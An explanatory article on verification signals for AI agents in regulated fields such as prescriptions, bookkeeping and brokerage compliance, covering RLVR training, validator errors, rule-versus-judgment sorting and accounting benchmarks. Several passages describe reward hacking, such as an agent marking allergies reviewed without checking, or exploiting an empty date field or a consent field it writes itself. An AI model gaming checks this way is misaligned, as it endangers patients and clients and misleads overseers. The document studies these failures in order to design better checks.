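# Verifiable feedback signals for AI agents in regulated work outside software

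## What replaces a test suite in regulated work

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it carry out a task in several steps and take actions such as sending a message, posting a ledger entry or placing an order. Programming suits agents well, partly because programmers already had test suites to check work automatically. Much of the work that firms now want to give agents has no equivalent, such as renewing prescriptions, closing a company's books at the end of the month, or monitoring whether a borrower keeps to the terms of a loan. Nobody can test a renewed prescription by running it like a program, so this work needs other checks. A verification signal is any output of a check that indicates whether an agent's answer or action was right or permitted.

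### What a test suite provides

A test suite is a set of small programs that run a piece of software and check whether it does what it should. If an agent has written a function that computes interest on overdue invoices, one test might call it with an invoice of €1,000, thirty days late, at 12% a year, and check that the result is €10. Another might use an invoice that the customer paid on time and check that the result is zero. The tests take about a second and give the same results each time they run on the same code. They check the finished function rather than the agent's claims about it, and someone other than the agent worked out the expected figures beforehand.

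Any check of finished work should clear a low bar before anyone relies on it. *UI-Mate* (2026), which describes how to build training tasks for agents that operate ordinary computer screens, requires every check $R$ to fail the state in which the agent starts, $\mathcal{E}_0$, and to pass a reference state in which the task is complete, $\mathcal{E}^*$:

$$R(\mathcal{E}_0)=0,\qquad R(\mathcal{E}^*)=1$$

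This requirement rules out checks that pass everything or nothing, but it doesn't ensure that a check captures the instruction. The two interest tests meet the requirement, yet a function that returned €10 for every late invoice would pass both.

A validator is a program that checks an answer or action against a fixed rule, without interpretation. When someone would have to read and weigh the answer or action, developers often use a judge instead, which is a language model that decides whether it meets a criterion.

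### How a check trains an agent

Developers also use checks to train models, through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The term comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models. Developers had commonly trained against a reward model, a second model that had learned to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a plain function that gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise.

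The algorithm that usually goes with RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The Chinese company DeepSeek then combined it with rule-based rewards in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the work that made the approach popular. One round of training goes like this:

1. The model receives a problem and writes several answers to it, sixteen in the case of *DeepSeek-R1*.
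2. A validator scores each answer, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The algorithm compares each score with the scores of the whole group and computes an "advantage" for each answer.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. It limits the size of each adjustment, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy.

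Let $r_i$ be the score of answer $i$, $\mu$ the mean score of its group and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the group's scores. The advantage of answer $i$ is then

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

If two of eight answers pass, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If only one passes, its advantage rises to about +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group.

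GRPO's formula uses the validator's verdicts and has no separate term for whether an answer is correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of validator errors, concludes that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the validator accepts, including wrong answers.

Mathematics and code came first because the checks already existed. For mathematics, *DeepSeek-R1* had the model put its final answer in a marked place, where a program could compare it with the known solution. For programming contests, a compiler ran the code against prepared test cases. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had observed that models find ways to exploit them in large training runs. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei argues more generally that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei lists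 five properties that make a task verifiable: everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely reflects the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked from better to worse. Wei adds that people can make a task more verifiable by doing work in advance, such as writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests.

In regulated work, the right answer is often disputed or slow to emerge. Two competent pharmacists may disagree about a renewal, and a lender may need years to learn whether a loan was sound. *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* counts healthcare, law and business among the fields to which training on verifiable rewards does not naturally extend. That assessment is fair for open questions with free-text answers but somewhat too pessimistic for agents, because their actions leave behind dates,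 amounts, account numbers and form fields, many of which a program can check.

### What regulation adds

The standard for an agent in regulated work comes from outside the organization using it. A clinic cannot rewrite the law on controlled drugs as a software team can rewrite a test, and the law is prose that was not written for automated checking. Its duties also apply to each action, so handling 98% of renewals correctly does not excuse giving one patient the wrong dose. An inspector who opens that patient's file expects to find a record of what happened, and a person or firm must be liable for it because the agent cannot be.

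The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, covers generative AI in the *GenAI* section of its 2026 oversight report. FINRA's position is that existing rules apply to AI as they do to any other tool. Rule 3110, for example, requires each firm to run a supervisory system designed for its own business, whether a person or a tool does the work. FINRA suggests that monitoring may include logging prompts and outputs and tracking which version of a model ran when. Firms remain responsible for compliance when they use these tools, as the law firm Debevoise also stresses in its client note *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

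FINRA's list of risks from agents includes acting without human approval, exceeding the authority that the user meant to give, and reasoning in so many steps that an outcome becomes hard to trace. It also includes badly designed reward functions, which could lead an agent to optimise for decisions that harm investors. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, by FINRA executive Ruppert, describes how firms have begun to explore using agents to execute trades, watch for suspicious trading and handle routine business processes. FINRA has since published its report for 2027, which also calls for firms to tighten their controls on AI, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026).

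### How a check can be wrong

A check makes a false accept when it passes incorrect work and a false reject when it fails correct work. The invented counts below describe a validator that checked 1,000 prescription renewals by an agent. In this example, pharmacists then determined whether each renewal was correct.

| | Check passed it | Check failed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal was right | 855 | 45 (false rejects) | 900 |
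| Renewal was wrong | 20 (false accepts) | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

The false accept rate is 20 out of 100 wrong renewals, or 20%. The false reject rate is 45 out of 900 right ones, or 5%. Patients will care more about the share of passed renewals that were wrong, which is 20 out of 875, or 2.3%. That share depends on the agent as much as on the check. If a worse agent got half of the 1,000 renewals wrong and the check kept the same two rates, 575 renewals would pass and 100 of them, more than 17%, would be wrong.

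Coverage is the share of possible kinds of error that a check can detect. A validator that compares the new dose with the old one cannot detect that a renewal went to the wrong patient. Such a validator can still have a low false accept rate, because a sample in which no renewal went to the wrong patient will make it look better than it is.

Reward hacking is gaining reward by exploiting the check rather than doing the task better. An agent rewarded for complete forms is reward hacking if it enters "yes" under "allergies reviewed" without opening the allergy list.

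According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), one symptom of an agent exploiting a check is that its score on the check rises while its performance on an independent measure falls. This symptom does not always appear, because an agent may exploit the check from the start, or raise its score while the quality of its work stays the same.

### One check, three uses

Firms and developers use verification signals for three purposes: as a training reward, as a gate that an action must pass before it takes effect, and as evidence when a firm decides whether to allow unsupervised action (action that takes effect before any person has reviewed it). A check that is good enough for one purpose can be useless for another, and the validator in the table shows why.

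As a training reward it may do quite well. Write $r^*$ for the truth about a renewal (1 if right, 0 if wrong), $\tilde r$ for the validator's verdict, $\rho^+$ for the false accept rate and $\rho^-$ for the false reject rate. If the errors depend on nothing except whether the renewal was right, the average reward, as Gupta and Joshi set it out, is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*]=\rho^+ +(1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

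A wrong renewal then receives an average reward of 0.20, and a right one 0.95. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so the constant $\rho^+$ drops out and the difference of 0.75 remains. Training still moves the agent in the right direction, but less strongly than it would with a perfect check.

The conclusion depends on that condition. Suppose all twenty false accepts came from forms without a date for the last visit, because the validator reads an empty field as today's date. An agent that sometimes leaves the field empty will be rewarded for it and do it more often, so the false accept rate will rise well above 20% during training.

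As a gate, the same validator lets 20 wrong renewals through to patients in every thousand, whether or not the errors are random. That might be tolerable for a skin cream but not for a blood thinner. It also escalates 125 cases, meaning it sends them to a person, and 45 of those don't need review. A clinic with a spare pharmacist may accept the extra work. A gate must reach its verdict before the action takes effect, so it can't use any signal that depends on how the patient fares afterwards.

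The validator is weakest as evidence for granting autonomy. The agent's pass rate is 87.5% and its true success rate is 90%, but nobody could have worked out the second figure from the first without the pharmacists. Training the agent against the validator makes this problem worse. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show that reward can rise while correctness falls, and that what developers observe during training is not in general enough to detect the wrong answers the check accepted. They use separate audits of correctness to overcome this. A clinic that trained its agent on one check therefore needs a separate measure of correctness to decide how far to trust the agent.

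The pharmacists' review, by contrast, is good evidence but a poor gate or training reward. Using it as a gate on every renewal would put a person back in front of every action, which autonomy was meant to end. Using it as a training reward would take far too much reviewer time. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first model in *DeepSeek-R1*, for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million answers. At five minutes per answer, one reviewer would need roughly 250 years of full-time work to review them all.

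### What makes a signal reliable

The most important property of a check is agreement with the real goal, meaning how closely a pass corresponds to what the patient, the client or the law requires. An automatic check can be perfectly repeatable and still measure something else. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training with "verifiable" rewards, warns that such rewards make scoring easy and reproducible but do not by themselves make the check equal to the goal. Coverage is the next most important property, because a check may agree with the goal on everything it examines but examine very little.

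The check must also be independent of the agent. A test suite loses its value if the agent can edit the tests, and so does a compliance check if the agent writes the record it reads, as in the allergy example. Gupta and Joshi trace errors in RLVR to four sources: the reference answer, the step that extracts an answer from the model's text, the checker itself, and any access that lets the model alter the checker or its surroundings. In a clinic, the medication list may be out of date, a program may misread a dose in a doctor's note, the coded rule may be wrong, or the agent may have permission to change the list. Only the last involves tampering by the agent, but training can teach an agent to exploit all four.

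A signal's speed and cost limit what it can be used for. Speed and low cost are also hard to combine with a close match to the goal, because the checks that come closest to what people care about tend to need an expert's time or a long wait.

### The signals available

Some rules consist of conditions that a program can settle. "Sent within three business days" is one such condition, or predicate. Others, such as "without unreasonable delay", call for judgment. Depending on the rule and the use, a firm can draw on these signals:

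- Answer checks compare an agent's figures, quotations and citations with a ledger, a filing or the cited source.
- Solver checks restate a written rule as a formula for an SMT solver, a program that works out whether any set of values can satisfy a formula of logic and arithmetic, and gives an example if so.
- Action checks test each step against the rules while the agent works, and can block it.
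- Rubrics are weighted lists of criteria, usually written for one task, against which a judge scores an answer.
- Expert review is the verdict of a qualified person on a finished case.
- Real-world outcomes, such as whether the borrower repaid, arrive late and reflect much besides the agent's work.
- An audit trail is a time-ordered record of what the agent saw, did and had permission to do, which others can check later.

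## Which rules a program can settle and which need judgment

A rule stated in one sentence can need two kinds of check. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, gives the example of a brokerage that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check the deadline by comparing two timestamps. If the firm learned of the conflict on a Thursday, it had to disclose it by the following Tuesday. Deciding whether the conflict was material takes judgment about how much it would matter to a client, which no calculation can settle.

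The US duty to report cyberattacks on listed companies also combines a judgment with a fixed deadline. As of May 2024, a company had to determine "without unreasonable delay" whether an incident was material, according to a staff statement from the securities regulator, the SEC (2024). Once it decided that an incident was material, it had four business days to file a notice, as the law firm Goodwin (2024) explains. If an agent never records a decision on materiality, the deadline validator has no start date and cannot report a missed deadline.

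A program can't settle whether a misstatement is material by applying a numerical threshold alone. Accountants have long used a rule of thumb that misstatements below 5% are immaterial, but SEC staff rejected exclusive reliance on that or any other numerical threshold in a bulletin printed in the Federal Register (1999). Acito, Burks and Johnson, in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, reviewed companies' letters to the SEC and found that managers usually judged an error immaterial even though it exceeded 5% of earnings. Managers have an interest in calling their own errors small, so a 5% validator might sometimes have been right where they were wrong, but identifying those cases would take the same judgment that the threshold was supposed to replace.

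### Breaking a rule into predicates

Before deciding whether an action complies, a firm has to work out which rules apply to it. *Which Rules Matter Now?* (2026) treats these as separate steps. If the firm overlooks a rule, an agent can pass every check and still break that rule.

The next step is to split each rule into predicates. *Code-as-Auditor* (2026), which describes a system for turning regulations into programs, splits each requirement by who must act, what they must do, by when, and in which jurisdiction. A case meets the requirement only if every condition is true, and the system can return "None" if the case file lacks the information to decide. The disclosure duty might break down like this:

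| Predicate | How to settle it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The duty applies to this firm | Look up the firm's registration | Validator |
| The conflict is material | Weigh how much it would matter to the client | Judge |
| The client received a disclosure | Look up the mail server's log | Validator |
| The disclosure explains the conflict adequately | Read it and weigh what it leaves out | Judge |
| It went out within three business days | Compare two timestamps | Validator |

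Sending a predicate to the wrong kind of check causes problems in either direction. If a firm gives "material" to a validator that searches the disclosure for the word "conflict", the validator will pass every disclosure that mentions a conflict, and the firm's records will show compliance that nobody assessed. Rhodes calls this over-claiming. It is hard to notice because a pass from the wrong kind of check looks like any other pass. Under-claiming is the opposite error, such as paying for a model call to compare two dates. It wastes money, but anyone who counts the calls can see it.

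Some firms will need both kinds of check on one action. *Sapien* (2026), which describes a system for enforcing policies on agents, has a judge make decisions within limits that a program enforces. If a user asks an agent to summarize a file and email the summary to Alice, the program allows the agent to read that file and send one email to Alice's address, and the judge decides whether the email is a faithful summary. Malicious text in the file might fool the judge into passing a bad summary, but the agent still can't email anyone else. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents in regulated businesses, also has a separate layer of 53 rules that a program checks, such as rules about the order of events and permission to use a tool. An agent passes that layer only if it follows every rule that applies to its task.

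### Rules and standards in law

Legal scholars have long drawn a similar distinction between rules and standards. A "rule", in their narrow sense, is a command whose content is fixed before anyone acts, such as a speed limit of 100 km/h. A "standard", such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, gets its content only when someone judges the conduct afterwards.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the two by cost. Rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them later. People are also more likely to do what the law wants if they can find out at low cost what it requires, which favors rules. But a rule can catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct. So a rule is worth its drafting cost if the same situation comes up often, and a standard is better if cases are rare and varied.

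By this reasoning, agents strengthen the case for rules, because an agent may handle thousands of similar cases a day and a standard requires a new judgment in each. But a firm can replace standards with rules only in its own policies. It could try to avoid judging materiality by disclosing everything, but SEC staff warned against doing that for cyberattacks. Goodwin explains that if companies reported every incident as material, investors might no longer be able to tell which ones were.

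The line between rules and standards is also not always sharp. Surden argues in *The Variable Determinacy Thesis* that the predictability of legal outcomes varies by context. Even a numerical rule can leave choices open. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* describes an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote a program to issue speeding tickets from a car's recorded speed on one commute. The results ranged from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit, partly because the programmers had to decide whether consecutive readings were one offense or many. Someone has to make similar choices about the three-day deadline, such as which employee's knowledge starts the clock and which holidays count, before a validator can check whether it was met.

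### How well models sort predicates

Sorting predicates by hand is slow. Rhodes cites a count of more than a million binding restrictions in US federal regulations, thousands of which may apply to a single firm. As a faster alternative, Rhodes tested whether language models can identify which predicates a program can settle.

The test used 832 predicates from six sources. Two sources supplied clear cases. IFEval is a set of instructions that programs can check, and MT-Bench is a set of open-ended questions whose answers need judgment. The others were the EU AI Act, FINRA guidance, the rules of a credit agent already in use, and a synthetic set with known labels. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B labeled each predicate "decidable" if a fixed procedure could settle it from stated facts, without interpretation, and "judgment" otherwise. The models produced about 22,000 labels,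 including repeats with reworded instructions and predicates.

Rhodes measured agreement between pairs of models with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Let $p_o$ be the share of predicates to which two models give the same label, and $p_e$ the share on which they would match if each assigned its labels at random, at its own usual rate. Then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. GPT-4o labeled 41 of the 231 predicates from the AI Act and FINRA as decidable, and Llama labeled 145, including 39 of GPT-4o's 41. The two models therefore agreed on 123 predicates (53%), counting the 39 that both labeled decidable and the 84 that neither did. Chance alone would give 42% agreement, so kappa is about 0.20.

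Agreement (kappa) was between 0.92 and 0.99 on the clear cases but only between 0.20 and 0.50 on the regulatory text, where at least one of the four models dissented on 65% of the AI Act predicates and 52% of the FINRA ones. The models also erred in opposite directions. Llama classified 37% of the predicates that needed judgment as decidable, and Sonnet 22%, while GPT-4o classified 74% of the decidable ones as needing judgment, and Opus 54%.

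GPT-4o over-claimed on only 1% of the regulatory predicates that needed judgment, but on the credit agent's own rules its rate was 71%, the highest of the four models. The other three also over-claimed more on the agent's rules. Rhodes suggests that an agent's rules look mechanical because they name data fields. For example, one rule bars the agent from setting `customer_consent_logged` to true without explicit consent, but someone has to decide whether the customer's words amounted to consent.

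This result on the agent's rules is the most worrying for firms but the least secure. It rests on 24 predicates that needed judgment, and the rule-set had marked 20 of them for grading by both methods. If those 20 count as decidable instead, only four remain. GPT-4o over-claimed on three of the four and Opus on one, so the models rank in the same order, but four predicates are too few to show how often they err.

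Adding a decision procedure and worked examples to the prompt reduced the share of AI Act predicates on which the models disagreed from 65% to 34%, but they often agreed on the wrong label. Across the regulatory text, the models were correct on only 57.7% of the 71 predicates on which they newly agreed, whereas always answering "decidable" would have scored 74.6%. Nearly all the errors understated what a program could decide, so the instructions had mostly made the models more cautious.

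### What sorting errors cost

The choice between a permissive and a cautious model has a price on both sides. Let $N$ be the number of predicate checks in a month, $q$ the share that go to validators, $f$ the share of those that needed judgment, $c$ the cost of a judge call and $L$ the average loss from a judgment that nobody made. Validators cost almost nothing to run, so in Rhodes's cost model the total is

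$$N(1-q)\,c+N\,q\,f\,L$$

The table applies this to 100,000 checks. It uses Rhodes's figures for regulatory text, an invented price of one cent per judge call, and the assumption that every predicate comes up equally often.

| | Sonnet does the sorting | GPT-4o does the sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Share sent to validators | 65.8% | 17.7% |
| Share of those that needed judgment | 11.2% | 2.4% |
| Bill for judge calls | €342 | €823 |
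| Judgments that nobody made | 7,370 | 425 |

Using Sonnet saves €481 but leaves about 6,900 more judgments unmade. It is cheaper overall only if those extra unmade judgments cost the firm less than about seven cents each on average, which is hard to imagine in lending or medicine.

Errors also compound, because a rule is routed correctly only if all its predicates are. If a sorter routes 97% of predicates correctly and its errors are independent, its chance of routing a ten-predicate rule correctly is $0.97^{10}$, or about 74%. To reach 99% for the whole rule, it would have to route about 99.9% of predicates correctly. In practice, errors may cluster in the same few rules, which would leave more rules free of error. Many errors will also be under-claims, which only add a model call.

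### Testing the check instead of trusting the label

Rhodes's alternative is a procedure called COVER, short for "corroborate-then-verify". It uses the models' labels only to decide which predicates to try first:

1. Several models label each predicate. Those that all of them call decidable are nominated and go to the front of the queue. Others can follow if the budget allows.
2. A model writes a check for the predicate. The check names the fields it needs from the record of the agent's action and applies a simple operation to them, such as a comparison, a lookup or a count.
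3. The procedure rejects any check that merely hands the whole question back to a model, for example by having it fill in a single field called "adequate".
4. The check must read fields that other systems produce and the agent cannot write.
5. Changing the value of a field must change the verdict in at least one case.
6. The verdict must stay the same when a program rewords the record without changing its meaning.
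7. A check that passes all these tests replaces the judge for that predicate. Every other predicate goes to a judge.

The deadline predicate should pass. Its check would read the time a compliance system registered the conflict and the time the mail server sent the disclosure. Moving the disclosure time back by a week would change the verdict, but rewording the record would not. The consent rule fails at step 4 because the agent writes the `customer_consent_logged` field, so checking it would only confirm that the agent reported consent.

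Rhodes tested COVER on the credit agent's 73 predicates, 49 of which counted as decidable, using 36 synthetic records of agent actions. Unanimous labels alone would have admitted 41 predicates, seven of them wrongly. COVER rejected five of those seven but also at least half of the correct nominations, and ended with 20 predicates, three of them wrong. The share of wrong admissions fell only slightly, from 17% to 15%, while the share of judge calls saved fell from 56% to 27%. Rhodes had aimed for higher precision than unanimous labels at a similar saving, and reports that COVER did not achieve this.

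A firm that used COVER would leave fewer judgments unmade, mostly because it would automate less. It would also need to read the checks that passed, because none of COVER's tests can detect when a check covers only part of an obligation. For example, one of the agent's obligations had three clauses, and the check written for it tested only one.

### Why agreement with a judge proves little

Before settling on these tests, Rhodes tried a simpler one. A model wrote a check for each of 173 AI Act predicates. A predicate counted as decidable if its check agreed on every test case with a reference judge, a language model whose verdicts served as the standard.

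This gate admitted 43 of the 173 predicates. Of those 43, 79% were truly decidable, compared with about 67% of all 173. But the judge had given the same verdict in every case for 16 of the 43, so a check could match it without examining anything. Of the other 27, 66.7% were decidable, little more than the 62.2% among all the predicates on which the judge's verdict varied. Across the full set, checks that had agreed more with the judge in earlier cases also agreed more in later ones, with the rate rising from 30% to 77%. The share of decidable predicates did not rise steadily with it.

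The gate measured whether a program could reproduce the verdicts of its reference judge, but a program can do that even when the question isn't mechanical. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 an invented car-accident dispute that 61 US federal judges had already decided. Some versions set a standard that applied the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. In those versions, GPT-5 always chose the state where both parties lived, which the experiment treated as the right answer. A one-line program that looked up the parties' home state would always match GPT-5 here, and a gate with GPT-5 as its reference judge would admit it. Yet the human judges reached the expected answer only 52% of the time across all versions, and Posner and Saran note that some departures under the standard may have been a proper use of discretion.

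Rhodes had only 27 informative predicates, too few to rule out that agreement between models helps a little. Shared errors are a stronger argument against relying on agreement. If the judge and the models that sort the predicates misread a rule in the same way, a check that copies the misreading will get a perfect score. Asking one model repeatedly doesn't help either. Rhodes had a model read each field five times and found that its consistency separated decidable predicates from the rest no better than chance. One check depended on whether the agent had given advice on restructuring a debt, and the model gave the same answer every time even though the question required judgment.

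### Would people sort them better?

People might also disagree about these predicates, so the models' low agreement could reflect vague law rather than a weakness of the models. Rhodes argues that vagueness should have made the models hesitate, whereas they gave confident and opposite answers, but the instructions forbade hedging. A rewording test provides better evidence against the vague-law explanation. When a program rephrased disputed predicates without changing their meaning, GPT-4o reversed its own label on 44% of them, compared with 7% of undisputed ones. Opus reversed 33%, compared with 5%. Vague law doesn't explain why phrasing should matter so much, although Sonnet and Llama showed no such clear effect.

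The study does not measure how much people would disagree, because only one person labeled any of the regulatory text. A model assigned the reference labels for the AI Act and FINRA predicates, so the error rates and their directions depend on that model's reading, but the agreement figures don't, because they compare the four models only with one another. On 53 whole FINRA rules labeled by the human annotator, kappa between the models was again low, at 0.34 to 0.48. But the models no longer erred in opposite directions, and every model under-claimed far more than it over-claimed. Rhodes attributes this to the use of whole rules, few of which a program can settle. The annotator judged 20 of the 53 rules decidable, whereas 153 of the 231 smaller predicates were labeled decidable, which is a good argument for splitting rules up before sorting them.

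Newer models may also do better. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 date from 2024. Rhodes added one reasoning model, which over-claimed even more, but it was small, with 14 billion parameters. In Posner and Saran's experiment, the only models that followed the law less often than the human judges were older ones without reasoning training.

People sometimes misjudge which rules a program can settle. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, asked 15 teams to turn part of the US bankruptcy code into software. Only two teams correctly coded the clear part, which requires a separate answer for each type of debt. The text also contains the phrase "undue hardship", which courts interpret case by case. None of the nine teams made up only of computer scientists recognized it as ambiguous. All six teams with a law student did, but five then replaced the courts' tests with stricter ones that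 were easier to code, often using the federal poverty line instead of a "minimal" standard of living. The participants were students with a few hours for the task, so a bank's compliance team should do better, but it will face the same temptation to choose whatever is easy to code.

Even so, a firm with one agent should have people sort the predicates. Whether a predicate needs judgment doesn't change from one action to the next, so people have to decide only when the rule is new or has changed. At five minutes each, the credit agent's 73 predicates would take one person about six hours, and a second person could sort them independently to show which ones are disputed. A firm with thousands of rules would have more work, and *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026) finds few public collections of executable compliance rules that firms could share.

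Some predicates will remain disputed even after a model judge rules on them. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that forcing a verdict on an indeterminate case leaves the value judgment to the model while making the verdict appear to follow from the criteria. For those predicates, the judge must be able to answer "unclear" and pass the case to a person.

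## Checking answers against ledgers, filings and citations

After a firm sorts its rules into predicates, it still has to write the validators. Accounting and tax are good places to start, because businesses record transactions in a structured form and bookkeepers already check one record against another. Legal citations can also be checked, because anyone with access to the cited decisions can look them up.

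### Four layers of checking

The simplest layer checks format and required fields. In *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, Milsom (2025) gave agents twelve office tasks, including a client's year-end tax summary. That task's validator checks that the report is in the right folder, has the columns Section, Item and Amount, and gives every amount to two decimal places. Such checks can easily be too strict or too lenient. A byte-for-byte comparison with a reference file rejects a correct table whose rows are in a different order, while a check that only tests whether a file exists accepts an empty one. Milsom's validators ignore row order and strip currency symbols before comparing numbers, but they require exact file names and columns where the instructions specify them.

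The next layer checks arithmetic rules that hold for any correct set of books. Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction as a debit to one account and an equal credit to another. Total debits must therefore equal total credits, and a company's assets must equal its liabilities plus its owners' equity. An agent that records a €540 expense but only €450 owed to the supplier breaks both rules.

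A validator can also check that documents agree with each other. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of accounting tasks, includes one in which a US manufacturer has a supplier's invoice for £37,480.16. A notice gives the exchange rate on the invoice date as 1.3234 dollars to the pound, so the company owes 49,601.24 dollars. It later pays 51,422.78 dollars, at a rate of 1.3720, and the bank statement shows the same amount. The books agree with all four documents only if they include a currency loss of 1,821.54 dollars.

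The most thorough check is full recomputation, in which the program works out the answer itself from the source records. For the tax summary, Milsom's validator reads the client's files of income, gains and dividends, adds up the relevant columns and compares the totals with the agent's. It detects a wrong total whatever caused it, but not a dividend that is missing from the files.

Recomputation also requires a program that applies the rules correctly, and developers of new tax software may not have one. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2026) instead tests how answers relate to each other. For example, a higher income should never lead to a lower tax. This check alone is weak because a faulty program can pass it. In the paper's example, a single US taxpayer pays 10% on the first $11,600 and 12% on the next part, so the tax on $20,000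 is $2,168. A program that wrongly charges 12% on everything gives $2,400, but it passes because its tax never falls as income rises.

They therefore also compare how fast the tax rises at different incomes. An extra 100 dollars should add 10 dollars of tax just below the threshold and 12 dollars just above it, but the faulty program adds 12 both times. The comparison works only if the incomes are on opposite sides of the threshold. One formula in the paper requires only that two rates of increase be within 12 percentage points of each other, so a flat tax, whose rates are identical, satisfies it.

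### Books that balance and are still wrong

Suppose an agent keeps the books of a small design studio, which starts March with €10,000 in cash and no debts. Four documents arrive during the month:

| Document | Correct entry | Agent's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice to a customer for work finished in March, €6,000 | Debit receivables, credit revenue | The same |
| Repair bill, paid from the bank account, €1,500 | Debit repairs, credit cash | Debit equipment, credit cash |
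| Electricity bill for March, still unpaid, €400 | Debit electricity, credit payables | None |
| Customer's deposit for work due in April, €2,000 | Debit cash, credit customer deposits | Debit cash, credit revenue |

Every entry the agent made has equal debits and credits, and its balance sheet balances too:

| | Correct books | Agent's books |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | €10,500 | €10,500 |
| Receivables | €6,000 | €6,000 |
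| Equipment | €0 | €1,500 |
| Total assets | €16,500 | €18,000 |
| Payables and customer deposits | €2,400 | €0 |
| Owner's equity on 1 March | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Profit for March | €4,100 | €8,000 |
| Total liabilities and equity | €16,500 | €18,000 |

The agent has nearly doubled the studio's profit, yet the books pass the balance check and the cash matches the bank statement. To see why, count debits as positive and credits as negative. Let $e_i$ be the change that the correct entry makes to account $i$, and $e'_i$ the change that the agent's entry makes. Both sets of changes add up to zero, so the error does too:

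$$\sum_i (e'_i-e_i)=\sum_i e'_i-\sum_i e_i=0$$

Checking that total debits equal total credits can't detect a missing entry, an entry in the wrong account, or an entry with the same wrong amount on both sides. In a ledger with 50 accounts, the check puts only one condition on the 50 balances.

Comparing documents would catch some of the studio's errors. A validator that checks for an entry for every bill would find the missing electricity bill, and one that compares the month of the work with the month of the revenue would find the deposit. The repair is harder to catch because its supplier, date and amount are correct. A rule could assign every bill containing the word "repair" to an expense account, but work that extends a machine's life may count as part of the machine's cost, and deciding whether it does takes judgment.

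### Replaying an agent's entries

FinBalance tests whether models can keep books from source documents. Its reference answers come from a fixed program instead of from people labeling each case:

1. The benchmark's designers wrote business scenarios, accounting policies, tax rules and document templates.
2. A generator picks a scenario, fills in amounts and dates, and produces the invoices, contracts and bank statements, along with some irrelevant documents.
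3. A ledger program works out the correct journal entries and applies them to the opening balances, which gives the correct balance sheet.
4. For some records, the generator then introduces a contradiction, such as an expired tax exemption certificate behind an invoice that charges no tax.

The model receives the documents, the opening balances and a list of permitted accounts. It has to return a final balance sheet and journal entries that cite their supporting documents. If the documents contradict each other, it should return the type of contradiction instead of a balance sheet. The main test has 480 ordinary records and 230 contradictory ones. A certified accountant reviewed a subset of 143 records and rejected none.

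For each ordinary record, the scorer checks the balance sheet that the model reports. It also replays the model's journal entries through the ledger program and checks the balance sheet that they imply. The two scores often differ widely:

| Model | Reported balance sheet correct | Replayed balance sheet correct | Entries submitted, relative to number expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | 91% |
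| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 53% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 94% |

DeepSeek Chat's entries produced the correct balance sheet seven times as often as the model reported it correctly. A firm can close this gap by having its accounting software add up the entries, as it would for a human bookkeeper, so the replayed score better indicates how useful an agent would be. No model reached 55% on that score. Most of the six models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better, but FinBalance provides clean text, while real documents have coffee stains and missing pages.

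The replay does not check the evidence for each entry. On the 143-record subset, Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries whose accounts and amounts were correct, so an auditor who followed its citations would often open the wrong file. Instructions to cite more carefully reduced that share by only 1.4 percentage points, while removing the irrelevant documents reduced it by 26.4. The model seems to have had trouble telling similar documents apart.

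### Feedback that favors agreement

Tumpati and colleagues also used the ledger program to help models correct themselves. If a model's reported balance sheet differed from the one its entries implied, the program returned the differences, such as reported current assets of $48,500 against $51,300 from the entries. The model then had one chance to revise its answer. The program did not give the correct figures or point to any particular entry.

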